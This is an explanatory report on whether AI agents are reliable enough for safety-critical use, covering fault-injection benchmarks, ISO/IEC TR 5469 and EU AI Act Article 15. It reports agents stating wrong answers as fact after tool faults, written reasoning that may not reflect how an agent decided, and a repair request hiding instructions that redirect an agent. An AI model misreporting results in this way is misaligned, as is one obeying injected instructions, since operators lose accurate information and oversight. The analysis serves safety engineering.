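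Most agents already score near the maximum for fault robustness, with twelve of the 15 scoring at least 0.95 and eight scoring 1.00. But the test was easier than a fault probability of 0.2 suggests. Going by the paper's pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times before returning anything to the agent, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so only about 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.105) return a fault to the agent. An agent that makes ten calls per task would encounter no faults in about four out of five runs. Nine-tenths of the faults are explicit errors such as timeouts, and only about one call in a thousand returns truncated data.

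Rewording the instructions harmed all 15 agents more than tool faults did. GPT-4o reworded them to imitate real users, adding abbreviations and typing mistakes but keeping the meaning. Scores for robustness to rewording, calculated in the same way as fault robustness, range from 0.76 to 0.96. A hospital would therefore have to test whether an agent responds the same way to "stop the heparin at 6 pm" and "heparin off @ 18h pls".

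Predictability matters if an agent is supposed to hand doubtful cases to a person. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. Newer models' average confidence is closer to their average success rate, but on τ-bench most agents' ratings were no better than chance at separating successes from failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. An agent that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a pharmacist couldn't use its ratings to decide which orders to check.

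The study has other limits. It covers two sets of tasks, with one agent program for each, and GPT-4o judged the safety violations. Rabanser and colleagues turned off random word choice where the models allowed it, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in use. They also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file or public websites, and closed these routes for the final version.

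The newest model they tested came out in May 2026, and Princeton University had not tested Claude Opus 4.8 as of its last update, so the scores may not apply to current models. Few researchers study how long such results stay valid. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers relevant to validating agents and found that 105 dealt mainly with behaviour and only 14 with validity over time.

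### Succeeding every time

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with a probability of 0.9, independently on each run. The probability of eight successes in a row is then

0.9⁸ = 0.43

For a 90% chance of eight in a row, it would have to succeed 98.7% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the agent is equally likely to fail every task. An agent that always solves the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the other one also averages 90%, but it solves 90% of the tasks eight times in a row. Its operator can find the tasks it fails and give them to someone else.

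Real agents seem to fall between these extremes. Gupta cites earlier work on τ-bench in which agents succeeded at about 60% of tasks on a single run but only 25% when repeated runs all had to succeed. If eight runs were independent and each had a 60% chance of success, all eight would succeed less than 2% of the time. The agents' failures must therefore have clustered on certain tasks, though not so strongly that requiring repeated success made no difference.

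A busy service repeats its work far more than eight times. If a pharmacy agent handles 100 orders a day and gets each one right 99% of the time, it will make at least one mistake on nearly two days in three. Rabanser and colleagues argue that high-stakes autonomous work needs between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. At 100 orders a day, that range means one mistake every ten to 1,000 days on average.

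### Why studies disagree about tool faults

Tool faults did more damage in ReliabilityBench than in the Princeton study. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta ran each model 480 times, covering three levels of rewording, two fault settings, two agent designs and two repetitions. A further 320 runs compared types of fault. A program rather than an AI judge checked whether the calendar, booking or order ended in the right state.

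With Gemini, the success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% under the heavier rewording, and to 84.0% when Gupta also added faults. Faults reduced reliability by 7.5% for a simple agent design and by 10% for one that also reflects on its failures. The simple design recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and the reflecting design recovered from 35 of 52.

Gupta's fault setting disrupts 17.5% of tool calls, about eight times the share of calls in which faults reached the agents in the Princeton study. It leaves retrying to the agent.

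Gupta also concludes that rate limits, which make a service refuse requests that come too fast, do the most harm. But in 80 runs for each type of fault, agents failed only five times with rate limits, twice with incomplete responses and once with timeouts, and differences this small could easily be chance. By the zero-failure rule, even 80 perfect runs would support only an upper limit of about 4% on the failure rate. Gupta did not test stale data or changed data formats separately.

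Kaynar and colleagues' results show why the type of fault matters. They gave agents built on four models 30 tasks with real files and databases, and aimed each fault at a particular request. Six of the nine fault types persisted no matter how often the agent retried, so it had to find another way to complete the task or admit that it couldn't. Across all runs, agents gave the right answer 45.6% of the time, reported a failure or gave no result 37.1% of the time, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact 17.3% of the time. The table shows four of the fault types.

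| Fault | Right answer | Wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact | Reported failure or no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Truncated but plausible data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |

Permission errors stopped agents from finishing far more often than truncated data did, but those failures were usually visible, so a person could deal with them. Truncated data often led to answers that looked finished. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

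Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured whether agents noticed injected faults. The test covered six models, 24 tasks and 1,920 runs, with at most one injected fault per run. Agents treated 91.3% of open tool errors as problems, but only 58.8% of plausible wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases with no injected fault, partly because the tools produce real errors of their own. Instructing agents to check every result made no difference.

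Yet Kraishan found that wrong values had no clear effect on whether a run ended in the right state. Two runs without any fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a small effect would be hard to see. The injected fault also changed only what the agent read, not the stored records, so an agent could tell a customer the wrong balance and still leave the database correct. A measure based only on the final state, such as Gupta's success rate or Kraishan's recovery rate, can miss this kind of harm.

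Judging the agent itself is also complicated because two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though a later tool call revealed the correct value in only one of them (*SSCBench*, 2026). A better agent might have corrected the mistake in that run, but the other may require a better tool or an independent source of data.

The evidence on whether more reasoning helps is mixed. In Kaynar and colleagues' test, agents presented wrong answers as fact 8.3 percentage points more often when they could not reason step by step. Kraishan compared models from the same families with and without extended reasoning, and found that the reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 points less often. They changed their plans more but recovered no better. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), which also tested agents with unreliable tools, attributes failures more to missed anomalies and poor recovery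 than to a lack of tool use or computing budget.

Engineers conventionally check a suspect sensor by comparing its reading with other information. Kaynar and colleagues tried something similar by having a stronger language model supervise the agent and ordinary code check its final answer. The code looked for the answer's figures in the tools' output and recalculated totals. Right answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and wrong answers stated as fact fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. But recalculating from half the rows would confirm the wrong total of $32,000. Catching that mistake requires information from outside the truncated data, such as the number of rows in the original table. Similarly, catching a stale blood result requires a timestamp.

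### From task scores to safety integrity levels

*HB-Eval* (2026), a preprint from June, ties agents' scores to tiers of evidence for IEC 61508 and for ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles. It reports 14,000 trials, 80% of them with an injected fault. Each fault was hostile input, corrupted context, a failed tool, random noise, or a combination of hostile input and corrupted context.

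The trials used three methods. In the first, six open-weight models, which anyone can download, attempted 6,000 tasks in fields such as healthcare, logistics and emergency response. In the second, five open-weight models went through 4,998 trials. Fixed rules, for instance on drug doses, determined 60% of each score, and the tested model's assessment of its own answer determined the other 40%. Self-assessment is a poor safeguard against mistakes the model cannot detect. In the third, a separate model judged GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, so the results may not describe current agents.

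The preprint's main result is an overall reliability of about 36%, based on agreement between two methods, which gave 36.2% for the six models and 35.6% for the five. But the five models' individual scores were 73.0%, 70.9%, 61.4%, 44.2% and 32.1%, an average of 56%. The preprint also says the two methods had no models in common, although Llama-3.3-70B appears in both, with 42.2% in one and 32.1% in the other.

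Three of the six models have the same score, 36.2%, which the preprint cites as evidence of a bottleneck common to different kinds of model. If each model had 1,000 independent trials, three equally good models would have only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of succeeding exactly the same number of times. The trials may not have been independent, because the tasks came from only five to ten templates per field. If the models passed and failed the same templates, their scores could coincide, but then the 1,000 trials would provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent ones.

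Tier 2, which is for production use with oversight, requires a probability of more than 95% that an agent's true reliability is above 80%. The agent must also score at least 0.85 for recovering from faults and 0.75 for recoveries that draw on its stored experience. No model in the preprint qualified for Tier 2. Tier 3 raises the reliability threshold from 80% to 95%.

Some of the preprint's probabilities are also wrong. For a model with 820 successes in 1,000 trials, it gives a probability of 0.89 that the true rate exceeds 80%. Its method, which initially treats all success rates as equally likely, gives an estimate of 81.9% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The 80% threshold is 1.6 standard deviations below that estimate, so the probability should be about 0.94. This is still below 0.95, so the verdict does not change. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which succeeded in 79.5% of trials, the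 preprint gives a probability of 0.91. Because the observed rate is below the threshold, the probability should be under one half, and for about 1,000 trials it is roughly one third.

The link to SILs would be unsound even if the arithmetic were correct. An agent with 80% success fails one task in five, while even SIL 1 allows a safety function to fail dangerously on no more than one demand in ten. Tier 3's 5% failure rate would fit within SIL 1 only if a failed task were equivalent to a dangerous failure.

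In many emergency-response trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered all the named priorities but failed because it left out required fields. Such a failure might cause no harm if the dispatch system rejected the incomplete form and alerted a person at once. Conversely, a plan can satisfy every rule in a test and still be dangerous because the test's designers overlooked a hazard. According to the preprint, its tiers do not determine a safety integrity level (SIL), and its scenarios lack a formal link to real hazards.

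To compare an agent with a SIL, an assessor would need to know how often a fault occurs, how often the agent responds to it with a wrong answer, and how often a wrong answer leads to harm. An agent might make 20 database queries an hour, of which one in 10,000 returns truncated data. If it turned 38% of those truncated results into wrong answers, as Kaynar and colleagues' agents did, it would give one about every 1,300 hours. SIL 1 in continuous operation allows at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average. To meet that limit, no more than about one in 77 of those wrong answers could be dangerous, even if the agent had no other faults. Fault injection can estimate the 38%, but the other figures have to come from service records and a hazard analysis of the hospital or plant.

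## ISO/IEC TR 5469, the international report on AI in safety functions

An agent's mistakes matter to functional safety only if someone's safety depends on the agent, so engineers must determine its role before calculating any failure rate. The main international guidance on this is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as TR 5469. Working Group 3 of SC 42, the AI subcommittee that the IEC shares with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), wrote it, and ISO/IEC (2023) circulated a draft. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is an identical national edition.

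TR 5469 is a technical report (TR) and contains only guidance. A company therefore cannot claim to comply with it and have an assessor check the claim, as it can with the requirements in IEC 61508. The working group had little settled practice to turn into rules. It noted that mature functional safety standards did not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbade it.

Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts and other outsiders take IEC documents as a guide to how the profession thinks things should be done, even if the documents contain no requirements. After an accident, a company might therefore have to explain why it had ignored TR 5469.

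### Three situations

ISO/IEC TR 5469 considers three ways AI can be involved with safety functions. AI can carry out a safety function, as when a neural network monitors a camera feed and stops a robot if someone comes too close. A conventional safety function can protect people from equipment that AI controls. And engineers can use AI to design or program a safety function that contains no AI.

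A single language model could be in all three situations at one chemical plant. If it writes the code for a shutdown controller, engineers can inspect the code before anyone relies on it. If it runs the compressors, the shutdown controller protects people when the model makes a mistake. If it replaces the shutdown controller, there is no backup to protect people from its mistakes.

### Usage levels and technology classes

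TR 5469 offers an example of a classification that combines the role of the AI with how well engineers can check it. The role determines one of six usage levels. The technology belongs to one of three classes:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify further methods that reduce the risk enough.
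- Class III: existing standards don't cover it, and nobody knows which further methods would be enough.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system and can make its decisions | Existing methods | Existing methods plus extra measures | No known method |
| A2 | Works inside a safety-related system but can't make its decisions, for example because it only runs diagnostics | Existing methods | Existing methods plus extra measures | No known method |
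| B1 | Helps to develop a safety-related system, with automated decisions possible in the resulting function | Existing methods | Existing methods plus extra measures | No known method |
| B2 | Helps to develop a safety-related system, with no automated decisions possible in the resulting function | Existing methods | Existing methods plus extra measures | No known method |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Existing methods | Existing methods plus extra measures | No known method |
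| D | Is outside the safety function and can't affect it, because of separation and limits on its behaviour | Existing methods | Existing methods | Existing methods |

The class depends on whether people can understand and check what the system has learned. A formula with three coefficients is in Class I if engineers set the coefficients by hand, and it can be in Class I if a learning algorithm found them and engineers then verified them. The parameters of a neural network are often too complex to analyse in this way. One product can contain parts in different classes. The libraries that run a neural network are ordinary code that engineers can review as usual, while the network itself is more likely to be in Class II or III.

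To find the extra measures for Class II, TR 5469 divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, learning from the data, and producing outputs. Engineers decide which properties they need at each stage, choose methods to achieve them, and set criteria for accepting the results. For a neural network that detects gas leaks, they might require training data from small and large leaks, a check that the network has not learned to associate leaks with a particular work shift, and an alarm within five seconds.

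These criteria have to fit into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The argument can rest on any general principle an industry already uses, for example that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, or that the new system is at least as safe as the one it replaces.

At every level except D, the AI may learn only during development. It is hard to tell whether an agent that keeps notes on past cases follows this rule, because its weights stay fixed but the notes change what it does next. TR 5469 advises great caution with systems that change their own behaviour.

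The scheme is hard to apply literally in some cases. Suppose a Class III language model writes 200 lines of code for a shutdown controller. The table lists no known method for this case, although engineers could verify those lines exactly as they would a colleague's.

### Three agents, step by step

Consider an agent that reads inspection notes and drafts maintenance orders. If it deals only with office heating and has no connection to any safety system, it is at level D, and its technology class doesn't matter. But at a chemical plant, some maintenance orders are for tests of the shutdown valves. A valve can stick without anyone noticing until the next test. If such failures occur at a rate λ and technicians test the valve every τ hours, a failure stays hidden for τ/2 hours on average, so the average probability that the valve fails on demand is about

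λτ ÷ 2

With λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test every year (8,760 hours), the probability is 0.0088, which is within the band for SIL 2. If the agent lets the interval grow to two years, the probability rises to 0.0175, which meets only SIL 1. By delaying the test, the agent indirectly affects the safety function without operating the valve, so it belongs at level C at least. A simple scheduling program that rejects any order delaying a safety test would remove this influence and could return the agent to level D.

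*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) describes the second agent, which checks sensor data for signs of a leak at a station where ships take on liquid hydrogen. It alerts the operator and starts countermeasures such as ventilation by itself. If the station's safety case relies on that ventilation, the agent is deciding within a safety function, which is level A1. If a separate shutdown system provides all the protection the station needs, the ventilation is an extra precaution, and the agent is at level C.

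The same researchers later built a system that only advises operators, described in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026). Small neural networks estimate the size of a leak from its first ten seconds. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then forecasts how the gas will spread and how uncertain the forecast is. Operators can use the forecast to act before the gas becomes flammable. If they don't, a conventional emergency shutdown system acts when the gas reaches a flammable concentration.

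Flehmig and colleagues put their adviser at level D because the shutdown system works without it. Level C seems a better fit, because TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and this adviser exists to make emergency shutdowns rarer. It could also make them more frequent. Suppose operators notice most leaks from the sensor display, and the shutdown system has to deal with one a year. If it fails once in 1,000 demands, it fails to stop a leak about once in 1,000 years. If operators come to trust the forecasts and overlook more leaks, the shutdown system may have to act twice a year. The same system would then fail to stop a leak about once in 500 years.

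The results also show why the shutdown system has to stay. The forecasts of hydrogen concentration were off by about 1.8 percentage points on average, and hydrogen can burn in air at concentrations as low as 4%. The data came from 22 experiments and ten simulations of a 5.8-metre channel, and a ship's compartment may behave differently. In the proposed design, the adviser and the shutdown system can share sensors, so a sensor stuck at a low reading could give both false data.

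The third agent closes the hydrogen valve itself. It is at level A1 if the station relies on it to close the valve. It is at level C if a conventional shutdown system will close the valve anyway and the agent can only close it earlier. An agent that can also reopen the valve or cancel a shutdown is again part of the safety function, because its mistakes can defeat the protection. The same model can therefore be at different levels in two stations, depending on which commands it can send and what happens if they are wrong.

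### Where a language-model agent lands

A general-purpose agent built on a large language model is probably in Class III, because nobody can analyse its parameters or list its possible inputs. Flehmig and colleagues likewise read TR 5469 to mean that current methods do not reduce the risk of highly autonomous systems enough.

The case for Class II is stronger when the model's use is narrower. If a model receives only sensor readings in a fixed format and can output only "alarm" or "no alarm", engineers can define the hazards of a false alarm and a missed alarm and test for them. They still can't explain how the model produces its output, so they would need to show that the extra tests were enough.

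A model's class depends on whether there is a known method for showing that its risk is low enough, so better benchmark scores do not move it out of Class III. The working group said only that no such method was known at the time of publication, so a new one could change the classification.

Taken literally, the table excludes Class III agents even at level C. This would rule out nearly every language model that runs hazardous equipment, because any controller's mistakes affect how often the safety system has to act. Yet protecting people from AI-controlled equipment is one of the three situations the working group set out to cover.

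Designers can resolve this by assuming that the agent may give a dangerous command at any moment. If the safety function can handle that, a worse agent cannot make the risk intolerable. The safety function then needs a continuous-demand rating, and designers cannot claim that the agent reduces risk. The agent must also be physically unable to change the safety function. A later section describes this approach in automated insulin delivery, where conventional safeguards surround a complex controller.

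Ladkin doubts that TR 5469 describes control systems properly. The passage Ladkin quotes describes a model that stores knowledge and an algorithm that consults it, for example to make a prediction. Ladkin compares this with an experimental NASA fighter aircraft in which a neural network adjusted the commands to the control surfaces during flight. Such a network issues commands instead of predictions, and receives the effects of those commands through the sensors.

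The objection is only partly convincing. Ladkin admits that prediction is just one example of an output, and the published wording differs from the quotation. But the working group did leave the feedback loop out of its three-stage diagram, though it noted that some AI systems change the situation they respond to. Agents do this constantly. For example, an agent that starts ventilation changes the next hydrogen reading, and a test on recorded readings won't show how the agent reacts to that change.

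### A monitoring framework for agents

Flehmig and colleagues propose two layers of monitoring during operation for agents whose behaviour nobody can verify in advance. The first layer uses a separate detector for each data source to look for inputs unlike those the agent learned from. If any detector raises an alert, the second layer shows a human operator how the agent is handling the input, for instance through its written reasoning. The operator then lets the agent continue, interrupts it or switches to a cautious fallback.

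In the hydrogen example, a detector flags an unfamiliar pressure reading. The operator sees from the agent's reasoning that it has recognised a possible early sign of a leak and started a cautious response, so the operator lets it continue. The second layer exists because an unfamiliar input does not always cause a mistake. An operator who saw only the alert might stop an agent that was responding appropriately.

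Nobody has yet tested the framework as a whole, and Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge problems with both layers. Detectors often raise false alarms. At a station with ten data sources, if each detector checks once a minute and is wrong 1% of the time, the operator gets 144 false alarms a day. An agent's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its decision, so a convincing explanation can lead the operator to approve a bad decision.

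The framework also assumes that the surrounding infrastructure is reliable, which excludes the failures in tools and software connections that testers inject. Many of those faults would pass through the first layer anyway, because a truncated table or an old blood result looks like ordinary input, and the second layer would then never start.

Time is another difficulty. Flehmig and colleagues recommend the framework for decisions that allow a person to deliberate, but their 2026 paper describes hydrogen leaks that develop within seconds and leave operators only minutes to act. At a hydrogen station, an automatic shutdown would still have to provide protection while the operator read the agent's explanation.

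TR 5469 treats human supervision with similar caution. It gives the example of a self-driving car that slows down on black ice. The driver can't see the ice, doesn't understand why the car is so slow, and takes over. Human supervision adds a risk here because the car had better information than the driver.

### The successor, TS 22440

ISO and IEC are now preparing a technical specification, which can contain requirements. They began with a single document, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, but closed that project on 6 May 2024 and divided the work into three parts. Part 1 is to contain the requirements, Part 2 the guidance, and Part 3 examples of application. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026.

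In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft and knew of no finished standard on the subject. They did not say whether Parts 1 and 2 were further along than Part 3. National standards bodies can still ask for substantial changes at the committee-draft stage, so a company designing an agent now can't safely treat a draft requirement as final.

The new series will supplement IEC 61508 rather than replace it. *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN's project for adopting Part 1, describes a document that covers the same three situations as TR 5469 and is for use alongside the applicable functional safety standards. A proposal that BSI, the British standards body, put out for comment explains that the series is needed because existing standards do not fully cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. The proposal also extends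 the work to security threats that can make an AI system unsafe.

Once the requirements are final, a buyer could ask a supplier to show that it meets them. Whether that helps with language models depends on how the series treats Class III. Part 1 could set out methods that bring some of these models into Class II, or it could leave them all in Class III.

### Whether to admit learned models

Some engineers want to keep generative AI out of safety-critical systems altogether. Cummings (2025), of George Mason University, stated the rule in a keynote talk as "Never in safety-critical systems". The case for this rule is strongest where a simple device can do the job. For example, a gas sensor and a relay can close a valve when gas reaches a fixed concentration, and a technician can test both. Replacing them with a language model would add failure modes that nobody can list, with little benefit.

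But simple devices can't detect some hazards; a relay can't recognise a pedestrian in a camera image, for example. Ladkin notes that self-driving cars use learned vision systems for this reason, even though engineers haven't settled how to verify them. Excluding learned models can therefore leave a hazard with no safety function at all. Engineers who would allow these models want their use justified by evidence, in the way TR 5469 outlines for Class II.

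The evidence would have to come from several sources. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests measuring how often an agent acts unsafely, whether it waits for confirmation before acting, and whether people can interrupt it. TR 5469 considers adapting the "proven in use" argument, in which engineers accept a component because of its service record. According to Flehmig and colleagues, the argument requires documented conditions of use, a low enough rate of dangerous failures, and an analysis showing that new conditions won't introduce dangerous faults. They regard its use for AI as an open question.

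At the end of 2024, the National Academies judged that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most of today's agents, fell short of safety standards, but they asked for careful consideration instead of a ban. In their view, learned components will never be perfect, so engineers should design the whole system to stay safe when a component is wrong. They also want components to maintain a verified level of accuracy in all the conditions they are meant for, including rare ones.

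One suggestion is to let a learned component act only when it reports low uncertainty. This can greatly reduce errors. Suppose an image recogniser is wrong 3% of the time and its uncertainty signal catches 99% of its errors. The remaining error rate is 3 in 10,000, still far above the target of one in a billion that the National Academies use for comparison. To reach that target, the signal could miss only one error in 30 million. Proving that would take as much testing as the zero-failure rule requires for any other component. The more practical use of the signal is to hand uncertain cases to a second sensor that works differently, such as radar.

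*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents for power systems, vehicles and robots, supercomputers and communication networks. It finds that the most credible designs all restrict what the agent can do. The language model interprets a request and plans the work, while conventional software that engineers can verify does the calculation or carries out the action. The paper concludes that unrestricted autonomy is not currently viable in any critical infrastructure.

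This agreement among separate fields carries some weight, but it mainly shows what researchers consider prudent. Few of the systems have the operating record needed to show how much safer the restrictions make them. Al-Refai and colleagues also warn that a weak point remains where the model's interpretation becomes an action. If an agent misunderstands an operator, it can pass the wrong question to a verified program, which will answer that question correctly without detecting the mistake.

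Much of the dispute is about whether a safety case may rely on a learned model. Even strict engineers can accept one as an extra alarm, provided that nobody reduces the other protection because of it. For example, the pressure tank needs its risk reduced by a factor of 2,000, and a conventional safety function that achieves this alone has to meet SIL 3. If the owner may also count on a learned detector for a factor of ten, a weaker shutdown system is enough. It needs to provide only a factor of 200, which is SIL 2 and costs less. But if the detector actually misses half of dangerous events, the combined factor is only 400, and the tank would exceed its design pressure once in 2,000 years instead of once in 10,000.

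An assessor would therefore need a way to decide how far to trust a learned model. Al-Refai and colleagues propose graded levels of assurance, with stricter evidence for agents whose mistakes have worse consequences. Operators would extend an agent's authority step by step and withdraw it when the agent leaves the conditions for which it was validated. Aviation and the car industry took decades to agree on comparable grades. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that there is not yet a common unit of evidence for comparing the test results of an agent that dispatches power with those of one that plans a drone's flight.

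## The EU AI Act's duty to withstand errors and faults

TR 5469 contains only guidance, but the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is law. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and places most of its duties on the companies that supply high-risk ones. Article 15 requires these systems to cope with errors and faults, but gives no figure for how often they may fail.

### Article 15, clause by clause

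The first of five paragraphs in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires a system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, according to an explanatory recital of the Act quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). The requirement therefore becomes stricter as the technology improves. But if even the best agents can't yet do a job safely, a supplier can't use the state of the art to determine how safe is safe enough.

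Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Under paragraph 3, the instructions for use must state how accurate the system is and by which measure. Article 13 extends this requirement to robustness, but neither it nor paragraph 3 prescribes a measure.

Paragraph 4 contains the duty closest to fault tolerance. It requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings, particularly those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. A hospital's stalled laboratory link and a database that returns half a table are examples of faults. Two sensors that disagree about the chlorine level would be an inconsistency.

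*The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes an earlier draft of the Act that simply required systems to be resilient. The final wording, "as resilient as possible", is easier for suppliers to obey because no system can withstand every fault. But it doesn't tell them when to stop, since they can nearly always add one more sensor. Under IEC 61508, engineers can stop once the remaining risk is tolerable.

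Under paragraph 4, suppliers "may" also achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, so redundancy is optional. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) nevertheless describes the article as mandating a fallback. The paper also proposes checking whether the supplier has tested the system under extreme loads, monitors changes in the data, and has injected faults in realistic conditions. These checks are sensible, but none appears in the article.

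The rest of paragraph 4 concerns systems that keep learning after they enter service. Suppliers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose one in ten electricity poles is defective in both the north and the south of a region. An agent assigns 60 inspections to the north and 40 to the south, and crews find six defects and four, respectively. If the agent then divides the next 100 inspections in proportion to the defects found, it will assign 60 to the north again, even though both areas have the same defect rate. It is unclear whether this rule, like TR 5469's limit on learning, covers an agent that keeps notes on past cases.

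Paragraph 5 covers attacks by outsiders. Where appropriate, suppliers must guard against tampering with training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and theft of confidential information. For an agent, such an input could be a repair request with hidden instructions to close other requests. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the duty concerns how the deployed system behaves under interference, not whether someone can steal the model.

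*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts eight requirements in Article 15, six on AI risks, one on process and one on documentation. None of them contains a number.

### Which medical and infrastructure systems are high-risk

An AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first, under Annex I of the Act, applies when the system is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment for health or safety reasons. Medical devices fall under this rule. Software that calculates drug doses for treatment is normally a medical device in its own right, and most such software needs an outside assessment. A program that only books appointments is not a medical device.

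The second route is Annex III, a list of uses that includes ranking emergency calls, dispatching ambulances and triaging emergency patients. It also includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, clarified that a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Under the same regulation, Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission can also limit parts of Article 15 for medical devices and other regulated products if their own rules protect people at least as well.

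The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, restrict the infrastructure category to operators that a member state has formally identified as critical entities. The same agent could then be high-risk at a national grid company but not at a small local one. Suppliers may not know which customers have been identified as critical, because that status can be confidential. The Commission says a critical operator can demand compliance in its purchase contract without revealing its status. The draft also excludes safety components in nuclear energy production, which other laws cover.

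### Two agents at the boundary

If an electricity company's engineers have already decided which repairs are urgent and an agent only plans the repair crews' routes and shifts, the agent is an organisational tool, which the European Commission's draft guidelines exclude. The guidelines also exclude software that manages trouble tickets for digital infrastructure, and software that predicts maintenance needs for gas pipelines while separate safety systems keep working.

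But the category includes AI that detects the need for maintenance when skipping it could directly lead to physical harm. An agent that reads inspection reports and decides that a cracked pylon can wait three months seems to fit. The Commission also considers whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A relay cannot stop a cracked pylon from collapsing, so this agent should count as high-risk. Its supplier might still object that the Commission excludes predictive maintenance for roads when it is only one of several precautions.

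Splitting the agent into smaller parts would not free the supplier from this duty. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories. In the Commission's view, this exemption doesn't cover a system that is part of a complex interconnected system, such as agentic AI.

The second agent balances load by moving demand between substations and disconnecting customers when supply runs short. Its supplier might describe its purpose as saving money. The European Union has excluded AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation from the high-risk category, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that can wrongly cut the power to people on home ventilators should therefore be high-risk, whatever its stated purpose.

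The draft guidelines, which predate that amendment, are less clear about load balancing. They count AI as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, but not if it detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check. The same product could easily fit both descriptions. The draft also excludes AI that forecasts grid imbalances because the European Commission sees no direct link to harm, although it accepts that a wrong forecast can affect grid stability.

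The draft guidelines concentrate on the physical integrity of infrastructure, but a grid can be physically intact while a patient's ventilator has no power. The guidelines are not binding, so the wording of the Act should prevail. Under that wording, the category probably includes an agent that switches load by itself but not one that only forecasts demand.

### When the duties apply

Suppliers do not have to comply with Article 15 yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to tie the start dates to when standards or other guidance became available. The law firm CMS explains in *Digital omnibus on AI* that, once the Commission confirmed this, the duties would have begun after six months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I, with a final deadline for each.

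The European Union dropped the link to standards in July 2026 and turned the final deadlines into fixed dates:

| Type of system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, including infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system already on the market before the requirements start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. If a supplier has lawfully sold even one unit by then, it can keep selling the same product without meeting Article 15. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

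Replacing an agent's underlying language model could well count as a significant change, though the law does not address this. A supplier might therefore keep an old model in service to avoid the new duties, but its users could then build up a service record.

Once the duties apply, the supplier of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the company that provides its language model, specifying the information and technical access the supplier needs to comply. The 2026 law introduced fines for breaching this duty, which should make it harder for a model company to withhold information its customers need for testing.

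### Standards on robustness

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write at the European Commission's request. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each published standard and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A supplier that follows a listed standard is then presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

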